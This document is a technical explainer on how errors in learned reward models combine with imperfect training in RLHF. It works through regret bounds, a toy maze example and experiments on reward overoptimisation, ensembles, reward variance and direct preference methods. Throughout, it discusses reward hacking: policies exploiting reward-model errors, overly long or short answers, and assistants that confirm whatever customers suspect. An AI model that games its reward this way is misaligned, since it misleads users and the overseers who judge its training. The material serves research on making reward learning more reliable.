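Let F be the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons. Let e be the training shortfall, the most by which the policy's average return in training may fall below the best possible average. A policy π is a possible outcome if, for some R̂ in F,

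G(π; R̂, Λ_train) ≤ e,

where Λ_train is the mixture of situations in training and G is the policy's average regret in that mixture, measured with R̂.

Adding reward functions to F or raising e can only enlarge this set. Real training has both a large F and a positive e. The tolerance test of Skalse and colleagues covers a large F with e equal to zero, and Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers a positive e when F contains only R*.

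### A bound on the loss after release

Three numbers limit how badly a possible outcome can perform after release:

- d is the largest gap between a policy's return under R̂ and its return under R*, over all policies and all situations that occur after release.
- e is the training shortfall.
- c is the most by which deployment over-weights any situation compared with training. If mistaken customers make up 1% of training conversations and 40% of later ones, c is 40.

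The policy's average regret after release, measured with the true reward, is then at most

2d + c × e.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Consider one situation, and let π* be the best policy there under R*. Switching from R* to R̂ lowers the return of π* by at most d and raises the return of the trained policy by at most d. The true regret is therefore at most 2d more than the regret under R̂.
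2. Now average over deployment. Regret is never negative, and each situation counts at most c times as much as it did in training. The average regret under R̂ after release is therefore at most c times its average in training.
3. The average in training is at most e, which gives 2d + c × e.

The bound assumes that the policy observes which situation it is in, so that its regret over a mixture of situations is the average of its regrets in each. It also assumes that every situation that arises after release occurs at least occasionally in training, since otherwise c is infinite. Both rewards must be on the same scale. Because e refers to the return under R̂ alone, if training penalizes drift from the starting model, e must include any return under R̂ that the policy loses because of the penalty.

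Harmless offsets, such as the five extra points for billing in one-turn conversations, don't change regret, so we can remove them before measuring d. Developers can't calculate d because they don't know R*, but the bound still shows which quantities matter and which of them a given remedy reduces.

### A mouse with an uncertain reward

A simplified version of the cheese-in-the-corner task shows how the two ambiguities interact. A mouse can go to the cheese or the top-left corner of a maze, and the run ends when it reaches either. The reward is w for the cheese and 1 − w for the corner, with w between 0 and 1. The raters care only about the cheese, so w is 1 under R*.

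Suppose the raters compare runs only in mazes where the cheese is in the corner. A mouse that gets there earns w + (1 − w) = 1, whatever w is, and any other mouse earns 0. Every value of w therefore predicts the same choices, and even unlimited comparisons would not narrow down w.

Training then uses a broader mixture, in which the cheese is away from the corner in 5% of mazes. These are the distinguishing mazes. Choosing the corner there costs the mouse w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 under R̂. If it chooses the corner in a share p of distinguishing mazes, its average loss in training is 0.05 × p × (2w − 1). With a training shortfall of 0.01, and no mistakes in the other mazes, the mouse can get away with this as long as

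p ≤ 0.2 / (2w − 1).

When w is below 0.5, R̂ favours the corner, and the same calculation limits how often the mouse can choose the cheese. The last column of the table gives the bound for a deployment where every maze is distinguishing, so c is 1/0.05 = 20. Here d is 1 − w.

| Weight on cheese, w | Cost of choosing the corner under R̂ | Distinguishing mazes in which the mouse may choose the corner | 2d + c × e |
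|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0–20% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0–33% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0–100% | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | −0.1 | 0–100% | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 50–100% | 1.6 |
| 0 | −1 | 80–100% | 2.2 |

The mouse loses 1 point under R* each time it chooses the corner, so its true regret equals the share of mazes in which it does so. The bound is exact when w is 1 or 0.6 and too pessimistic between those values. A bound above 1 is uninformative, because the mouse can't lose more than 1 point per maze.

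The first three rows have the same optimal policy, which is to go to the cheese, so the choice among these rewards would not matter if training were exact. But with a lower w, the mouse loses less reward by visiting the corner, so the same training shortfall allows more visits. A reward error that is harmless under exact optimisation can therefore widen the policy gap. When w is below 0.5, the optimal policy itself is wrong, and reducing the shortfall makes the mouse behave worse.

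All these values of w fit the comparisons, so the possible outcomes include mice that always go to the cheese, mice that always go to the corner and everything in between.

### When faults add up, multiply or cancel

Ambiguity about w is tolerated if every maze after release has its cheese in the corner. The mouse may still make a few mistakes, but their number doesn't depend on w. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about training. For a simple class of policies, a wrong reward for an answer has little effect over a limited training time if the starting policy hardly ever gives that answer.

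The losses add up when the two faults affect different situations. Suppose 10% of the mazes after release have red walls, and R̂ favours the corner in those mazes but has the right weights elsewhere. If training is exact in red mazes, the mouse always goes to the corner there, which loses 0.1 points on average across all mazes. If the training shortfall also makes it choose the corner in 20% of the other mazes, it loses another 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, for a total of 0.28. Fixing either fault removes exactly the loss that fault caused.

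When both faults affect the same situations, their effects can multiply. With w at 0.8 and exact training, the mouse loses nothing. With w at 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, it loses up to 0.2. With w at 0.8 and the same shortfall, it loses up to 0.33, because the wrong weight multiplies the possible loss by 1/(2w − 1) = 1.67. The bound can still be a sum because the term 2d already allows for the worst that the reward error could do in combination with the shortfall.

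A related product appears in Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They ask how far a policy's average score under R̂ can differ from its average under R* and prove that the difference is at most

C × (root-mean-square error of R̂ on the data used to fit it).

C measures how far the policy's prompts and answers have moved from that data. If the policy gives only one kind of answer, which made up 5% of the data, C is √(1/0.05), or about 4.5. An error of 0.02 can then grow to 0.09. Tang and colleagues also prove that C is at most a factor for the change in prompts times a factor for the change in answers. If the prompts have also narrowed to a kind that made up 5% of the data, C can reach about 4.5 × 4.5, or 20, and the error can reach 0.4.

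This gives a less pessimistic alternative to d, which accounts for the largest error anywhere. But to bound regret, we have to apply the result to both the trained policy and the best policy under R*, and the data may cover the best policy poorly too. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that comparisons don't usually reveal the error on the original data. Like c, C is infinite if the policy gives answers that the data could never contain.

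Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a case in which neither fault has to cause harm on its own. They assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model but that R* is too complicated for the reward model to represent. Suppose raters prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones after that, while the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. If most answers in the data are shorter than 150 words, the best-fitting line rewards every extra word. This works well for short answers, but training the policy on it makes answers longer, until they pass 200 words and the reward model still favors longer answers when raters prefer shorter ones.

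More comparisons of the same kind would fit the same line more precisely. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that even unlimited data and training may not lead to the best policy. A more flexible model could learn the whole curve from unlimited data if the data included some long answers. The straight line would also be good enough if there were no drift towards long answers.

To correct this, they refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. If the policy has become three times as likely to give each of two answers, that pair counts nine times as much. This requires no new labels, and they report better policies than standard training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. But a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the fit, and refitting after every policy update would take too much computation, so they refit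 in stages. They don't claim that the corrected method always finds the best policy.

Errors can also cancel. With w at 0.45, the optimal policy under R̂ is to go to the corner, but choosing the cheese lowers the reward by only 0.1. The mouse could choose the cheese in every distinguishing maze and lose only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 in training, which is within the shortfall. It would then behave perfectly by R*, but only because training was inexact. Doubling the training time alone might make it go to the corner instead. Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors can even speed up progress on the true reward if they steer training away from mediocre answers.

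Finally, one fault can hide the other. Suppose w is 0.3 and the mouse always goes to the corner. If the developers test it in distinguishing mazes but score it with R̂, it earns 0.7 in each, the highest possible score. The same test would have revealed the mouse's fault if R̂ had been right. A policy can also hide a bad reward. If the mouse goes to the cheese out of habit, the developers have no reason to suspect that w is 0.3, and the problem appears only when someone trains a new mouse with the same reward.

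### Better training with a doubtful reward

The remedies for the policy gap, including minimax regret training, rely on the reward being right in situations that distinguish one goal from another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual situations, and they leave methods that treat the goal as uncertain there to future work.

Without the assumption, if minimax regret training with R̂ succeeds, the policy's regret under R̂ is at most e in every situation. How common each situation was in training then no longer matters, so the bound falls from 2d + c × e to 2d + e. In the example, the second term falls from 0.2 to 0.01, but 2d doesn't change.

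This helps a lot if w is well above 0.5. With w at 0.8, the mouse has at most a 0.01/0.6, or 1.7%, chance of choosing the corner in any given maze, whereas ordinary training allowed it to choose the corner in 33% of distinguishing mazes. With w at 0.6, the chance is at most 5%, compared with 100%. But with w at 0.3, the mouse now has to choose the corner at least 97.5% of the time, where ordinary training required only 50%, because the adversary looks for mazes where the mouse falls short under R̂, and those are the ones where it goes to the cheese. Better training also ends the lucky cancellation at 0.45, where the mouse now has to choose the corner at least 90% of the time.

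Comparisons are likely to be scarce in these mazes. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons, each between two runs in the same randomly chosen training maze. About 50 will come from distinguishing mazes, and these give information about w only if one run goes to the cheese and the other to the corner. If the mouse chooses the corner half the time, about 25 of the 50 are informative. If it chooses the corner 90% of the time, about 9 are, and at 99% only about 1 is, so a mouse that has settled on the proxy goal produces almost no evidence against it.

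With β at 1, the raters choose the cheese in 73% of these mixed pairs, while a reward model with w at 0.8 predicts 65%. This difference exceeds two standard errors only with about 120 mixed pairs. A reward model with w at 0.5 predicts 50%, and fewer than 20 pairs are enough to distinguish it from one with w at 1. So 25 pairs would show that raters prefer the cheese but not how strongly, and the strength of the preference matters when training is inexact.

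Planning for the worst case, as Lazzati and Metelli propose, helps little here. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret goes to the cheese or the corner with equal probability, and loses half a point per maze on average under R*.

Developers could address this by building mazes that put the cheese and the corner in different places, then having raters compare a run to each. A few hundred such comparisons would be cheap, but developers would first have to think of the corner as a possible goal. An adversary that searches for high regret can help find such mazes, but developers should ask raters about them before training on them, since training first may strengthen the wrong behaviour.

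### Frozen rewards and new policies

One way to uncover a reward error is to freeze R̂ and train a second policy on it from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried this briefly with video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a paper to it, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the policy that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, because it produces the behaviour that raters compare. They call the new policy the relearner. They scored both by the true reward, which they knew because their raters were simulated. The raters' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a wrong choice model can't explain the results.

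Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run forwards without wasting effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, collected in 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each total, they trained ten reward models and five relearners per reward model.

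Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. A developer who looked only at the sampler would have judged the 8-million-step runs the best, even though their reward models were the worst at training a new policy.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data explain this. In an example run with 8 million steps, the compared segments were concentrated at high true rewards because the sampler quickly became good at running. In an example run with 1 million steps, the segments were spread more evenly across the whole range of true rewards. A reward model trained mostly on good running may give poor guidance to a new policy that can barely move. The sampler didn't have this problem because it was still clumsy when the reward model was being trained on clumsy behaviour.

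This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Even if it is correct, good running may still have scored well under the frozen reward, and the best policy under R̂ may have been a good one that the relearners never reached. In terms of the bound, the failure could come from a large d, a large e or both.

A second experiment shows the reward error more clearly. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20 × 20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers usually stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside, and the reward models sometimes assigned high rewards to places there. The researchers calculated the relearners' policies directly from the frozen reward, so inadequate training is unlikely to explain poor results. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but nearly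 as many did much worse, earning almost nothing.

Averaging five reward models, each fitted to a different resampling of the comparisons, solved the problem in this grid. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' performance hardly changed. The models assigned different rewards to the outside, so their false high rewards largely averaged out. Averaging works only if the models' errors differ. If five models of the mouse's reward all put w at 0.3, their average would still be 0.3.

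The results vary between environments. In a simple 10 × 10 grid, longer sampler training did not harm the relearners, although beyond 400,000 steps it moved the learned reward further from the true one. A successful relearner therefore does not prove that R̂ is accurate. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and rewards were simple, and that what helped there may not help in larger systems. They recommend that researchers retrain policies more often to test learned rewards.

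A failed relearner matters if developers plan to train a larger model with the same R̂ or to use R̂ in a new environment, because they then need a reward that works without the sampler's history. If they only need the sampler, in the environment where it trained, they can discard the reward model.

### Training both stages together

Updating R̂ as the policy changes should help, since raters then judge the kind of behaviour the policy now produces. Casper and colleagues discuss two problems with this approach and consider both tractable.

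One way the ambiguities combine is through a feedback loop, in which R̂ shapes the policy and the policy determines what raters see. Behaviour that R̂ overrates becomes more common in the comparisons, while behaviour it underrates disappears from them. Raters can correct an overrated behaviour as long as they still see alternatives to it, but they can't correct the score of a behaviour that no longer appears. If R̂ starts with w at 0.3, the mouse learns to go to the corner, and soon nearly every pair in a distinguishing maze shows two runs to the corner, which gives raters no way to express their preference for the cheese.

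The same dependence can prevent an agent from learning at all. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. The researchers explain that when an agent's behaviour shows little variety, people can't give it much information by comparing clips. Starting from human demonstrations helped, because the agent then visited parts of the game it would not have found by itself.

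The other problem is deciding how often to collect new comparisons. If developers collect them too often, they waste information in the labels they already have. If they wait too long, the policy moves into regions where R̂ is unreliable. Casper and colleagues point out that this is hard to notice during training without labelled examples from those regions. They suggest watching how far the policy has moved from its starting point and how much several reward models disagree.

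Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF on a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again. The policy exploited errors in R̂ less with each round, but still did so after the fourth in every variant they tested. Most variants improved little after the third round.

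Two of their design choices affect the feedback loop. Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, perhaps because the older pairs preserve evidence about behaviour that the policy no longer shows. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was also reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early mistakes. After a restart, the corrected reward model is used to train a policy without the earlier learned behaviours, so each round also tests whether the policy relearns them.

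Wolf and colleagues had a fresh source of judgements in every round, but some newer methods don't. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model labels the policy's latest answers as good or bad and then trains on those labels. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy but adds no information about R*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator can converge on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them. If w starts at 0.3, a reward model trained on its own labels would label runs to the corner as good, and further rounds could strengthen that mistake.

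## Language-model experiments that vary the reward model

Researchers who work with language models cannot measure R* directly, so they usually substitute a large reward model, often called the gold reward model. They use it to label pairs of answers in place of people, then train a smaller reward model, R̂, on those labels. They train a policy against R̂ and score it with the gold model. This design lets researchers change R̂ while R* stays fixed. It leaves out features specific to human judgement, so it can't show how much harm a wrong choice model does.

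### Pushing too hard on one reward model

Later experiments followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A gold model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to train reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao et al. then raised the score under R̂ with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one that R̂ scores highest.

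As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. Write k for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score then followed

k(a − b·k) for best-of-n, and k(a − b·log k) for reinforcement learning,

where a describes the early gain and b describes how fast errors in R̂ use it up. With best-of-n, the score peaks at k = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

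Simple random noise in R̂ would not explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose R̂ were R* plus independent noise, with R* and the noise both normally distributed and equally variable. Picking answers with a high R̂ would then partly select for high noise, so only half of each point gained in R̂ would be a gain in R*, but the gold score would never fall. Since it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or R̂ has some other kind of error.

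In their experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model had an effect similar to stopping early. It changed how far the policy moved, but not the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how much a policy can exploit errors in R̂ only by limiting how far the policy moves.

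How far is too far should depend on how many comparisons went into R̂, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than to pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average.

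The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it from 2.5σ to 4.5σ. Developers can also use this relationship to set a budget for KL divergence. K should grow roughly in line with log(pM), so each further unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The predicted √log M growth fitted the results better than linear or square-root growth, with R² between 97% and 99%. The close fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, while a real reward model generalizes from answers it has seen to similar ones. The theorem only bounds the gain from above and doesn't by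 itself predict the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

### Reward models that agree until a policy trains on them

A single R̂ can't show how many other reward functions would have fitted the same comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) sampled some of these alternatives. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then made five reward models from each T5 model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per size.

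On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they matched people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For choices between a helpful assistant's answers, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds selected a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant answers. Each model also scored the responses it selected higher than the other models did, and larger models did not close this gap. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for drift was weak, because the policy moved towards responses that its own reward model happened to score highly.

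Which R̂ the developers get therefore depends partly on luck, and they can't use an ordinary accuracy test to find out whether they got a good one. They could find out which reward models are wrong about the policy's new answers by collecting more comparisons of those answers, so this isn't quite ambiguity in the strict sense. More test pairs from the original source probably wouldn't help, because the models already do equally well on those.

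Eisenstein and colleagues next combined five reward models into one score, after removing the per-prompt offsets that would have made a median meaningless. The combined scores gave better policies than single models, and the best combinations used models with different pretraining seeds. But they didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all five reward models shared some biases. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual consistency and too wordy when it rewarded general quality, and assistants overused stock formats.

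### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why a more accurate model can train a worse policy. The missing factor is reward variance, which measures how far R̂ separates the answers that the policy is likely to give:

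variance = ½ · E[(R̂(x, y) − R̂(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are two answers sampled from the policy for the same prompt x.

Suppose the internet assistant gives a good answer half the time, a fair one half the time and a rude one almost never. One reward model scores these answers 0.51, 0.50 and −1. It ranks all three correctly, but nearly all of its range separates the fair answer from the rude one, which the assistant almost never gives. Another reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks the rude answer above the fair one.

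The earlier equation for mixtures of policies also describes a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, called a logit. Training raises the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y) · (R̂(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average score. For the good answer, this is 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.505) = 0.0025 under the accurate model and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 under the other. The less accurate model improves the assistant a hundred times as fast, and its mistake hardly matters while rude answers remain rare.

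Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandth of the variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. This holds for both the true reward and R̂. For simple policies like the one above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly is fast.

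To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as R*. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs from the policy and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Another reward model ranked answers in exactly the same order as ArmoRM but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the scores on the same scale before comparing variances. The table shows three of the five trained reward models.

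| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

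The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

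These correlations come from a handful of reward models. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers fall together, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. Evidence that variance matters on its own comes mainly from the squeezed model and the true reward. An inaccurate model's advantage is also temporary, because the true reward levels off sooner when the policy is trained with that model, and may then fall.

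The squeezed model has the same best answers as R*, so the difference between them would be tolerated ambiguity if training were exact, but it matters here because training is short. In the earlier bound, the choice of R̂ affects the training shortfall e as well as the reward error d. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but it would also weaken the drift penalty, and Razin and colleagues caution against treating it as a simple fix. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

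Variance depends on the policy as well as on R̂, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. The proof uses two excellent answers and two reward models. The first reward model gives a high score only to the first answer, and the second only to the second answer. A policy that sometimes gives the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model. Under the second, nearly all of its answers get the same score, so it gets almost no learning signal.

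Razin and colleagues found the same dependence with four public reward models and policies from the Pythia and Llama families. No reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest gains by its own scoring, but not in true reward, because its accuracy was low. Low variance may also help explain why new policies trained poorly on some of McKinney and colleagues' frozen rewards.

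### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Variance describes all the scores at once, while Shang and colleagues study how a wrong score for a single answer affects training. They reach the following classification.

| Error in R̂ | Effect on the true reward | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful, because training favours the bad answer | The policy can find it |
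| A bad answer scores above average but below the best | Harmful, because training can stall on it | It starts out more common than the best answer |
| An answer wrongly scores below the starting average | Usually harmless | It is not the best answer |
| A very rare answer has the wrong score | Harmless for a limited time | It is rare under the starting policy |
| A mediocre answer scores low | Helpful, because training passes it by | It starts out more common than the best answer |

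The surprising result in the last row follows from the formula for logits. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for a bad one, and the policy starts by giving them 1%, 91% and 8% of the time. The average reward is then 0.658. In training with the true reward, the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.342 = 0.003, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.91 × 0.142 = 0.129. The mediocre answer's logit grows faster only because that answer is more common, and the best answer becomes even rarer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, there are few other answers to compare it with, and progress almost stops.

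If R̂ wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average reward drops to −0.98. The best answer's logit now grows at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, about six times as fast as before, and the mediocre answer's logit falls. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

Reward variance at the start of training doesn't explain this. In the example, the variance is 0.24 under the true reward and 0.04 under the wrong one, yet the wrong one works faster. The variance under the true reward collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

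The theorem treats the answers as unrelated, but learning one answer often makes similar ones more likely. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and best answers have similar internal representations, rewarding the mediocre one need not hinder learning and may even be necessary. If their representations point in opposite directions, the stall gets worse and the policy may never reach the best answer.

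Whether an error in the reward model is harmless depends on the policy and the length of training. In the proof about rare answers, the limit on an answer's initial probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A wrong score for a strange answer may therefore have no effect at first but matter later, which would be consistent with gold scores that rise before they fall. A new starting policy might also give the same strange answer often from the beginning.

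The classification suggests a better accuracy test, which ignores a wrong ranking when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The new test usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Tests on the prompts used in training predicted the gains much better than tests on a public benchmark.

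They also checked the effect of mediocre answers using rewards that a program could compute. Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, had to follow two formatting instructions in each answer. When one instruction was much easier to satisfy at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a point only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. But in some other cases half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a large difference in starting difficulty is not enough to determine which reward to use.

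### Sending disagreements to raters

If only some errors in the reward model matter, developers would like to focus labelling on those. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for these errors where the reward model and the starting policy disagree, for example where R̂ scores an answer highly even though the policy gives it very low probability. Such a conflict may mean that R̂ captures something useful that the policy hasn't yet learned, or that R̂ is wrong. The method doesn't distinguish these cases and sends both to the labellers.

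It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the starting policy.
2. Rank them by R̂ and by the policy's own probability, and keep the prompts where the two rankings agree least.
3. For each answer, convert R̂ and the log-probability to standard deviations above or below their averages for that prompt. The size of the difference is the conflict score.
4. Send the prompts with the highest average conflict to labellers, refit R̂ with their answers, and train the policy on the new R̂.

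If R̂ places an answer two standard deviations above average and the policy places it one below, its conflict score is 3. If both place it two above, the score is 0.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, each trained on only some types of harmful request. For a second task, helpfulness, each was trained on only part of the data. The method is meant for human labellers, but the labels in these experiments came from stronger reward models or from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The table gives results with the strictest conflict thresholds and reward-model labels. The control used the same number of randomly chosen answers.

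| Method | Harm score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original R̂, no new labels | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| New labels for random answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| New labels for conflicting answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

When GPT-4o supplied the labels, the harm score was −3.53 for conflicting answers and −1.46 for random ones. The gain is therefore less likely to have come only from using the same model for labeling and grading.

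Stricter thresholds gave better policies from fewer labels, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the method finds the most damaging errors. But the random control also improved as its number of labels fell, with its harm score dropping from 2.27 at the loosest threshold to −0.64 at the strictest. Its answers were not selected for conflict, so something other than good selection must account for part of the trend. Comparing conflicting and random answers at the same threshold gives better evidence, and this comparison favours the method on both tasks at every threshold in the main results.

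More fundamentally, the method can't find errors on which the policy and R̂ agree. Liu and colleagues assume a strong starting policy, so they consider these errors low-risk. But if the internet assistant already tends to confirm whatever customers suspect, and R̂ overrates agreement, then the policy gives confirming answers a high probability and R̂ gives them a high reward. These answers therefore get a low conflict score and no new labels. Training strengthens the habit, just as it would if developers had never looked for conflicts. Labelling some randomly chosen answers as well would give developers a chance to notice the habit.

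### Training without a separate reward model

Direct methods serve as a control, because any problem they share with the two-stage method can't be due to having a separate reward model.

Direct preference optimisation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

R̂(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + f(x),

where f(x) is the per-prompt offset. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

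loss = − log s( λ log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − λ log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] ),

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one and s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The policy thus contains an implicit reward function, and fitting one fits the other.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They used direct preference optimisation and two related methods with different loss functions, each with seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Performance rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, much as Gao and colleagues had found with a separate reward model. With a weak penalty, policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model trained with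 IPO, one of the related methods, showed little or no decline.

Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relation between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries. Smaller models relied more on the length of answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

They trace the problem to a loss that doesn't constrain the policy enough. Suppose raters have compared answers A and B but haven't judged C. The starting model gives A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. One trained policy gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, and another gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. Both policies make A three times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. But the second policy mostly gives C, which no rater has judged.

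The second policy has also made the preferred answer A less likely than it was at the start. Researchers have often seen this in practice with direct methods. Rafailov and colleagues found that some decline accompanied better summaries and a larger decline accompanied worse ones, so a decline alone isn't a reliable warning sign.

The comparisons don't determine the value of C in the two-stage method either, but R̂ must give C some score. The policy will sample C during training, and the score will then raise or lower C's probability. This may correct the policy if R̂ has learned from A and B what makes a good answer, but if R̂ overrates C, the policy will learn to produce it more often. Direct training on a fixed set of comparisons never samples C, so the outcome depends on how the network happens to shift probability among answers that are not in the data.

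A related method applies to longer behaviour and assumes that people judge by regret. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the fact that for a policy that is optimal with a bonus for varied behaviour, the logarithm of an action's probability is proportional to its advantage. The regret model can therefore use the policy's own log-probabilities. Without discounting and with the constant of proportionality at 1, the probability of preferring the first segment is

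P = (product of its action probabilities) / (the same product for both segments, added together).

If the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the two actions in the other segment 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.4 and 0.1. The model then predicts that people prefer the first segment 80% of the time.

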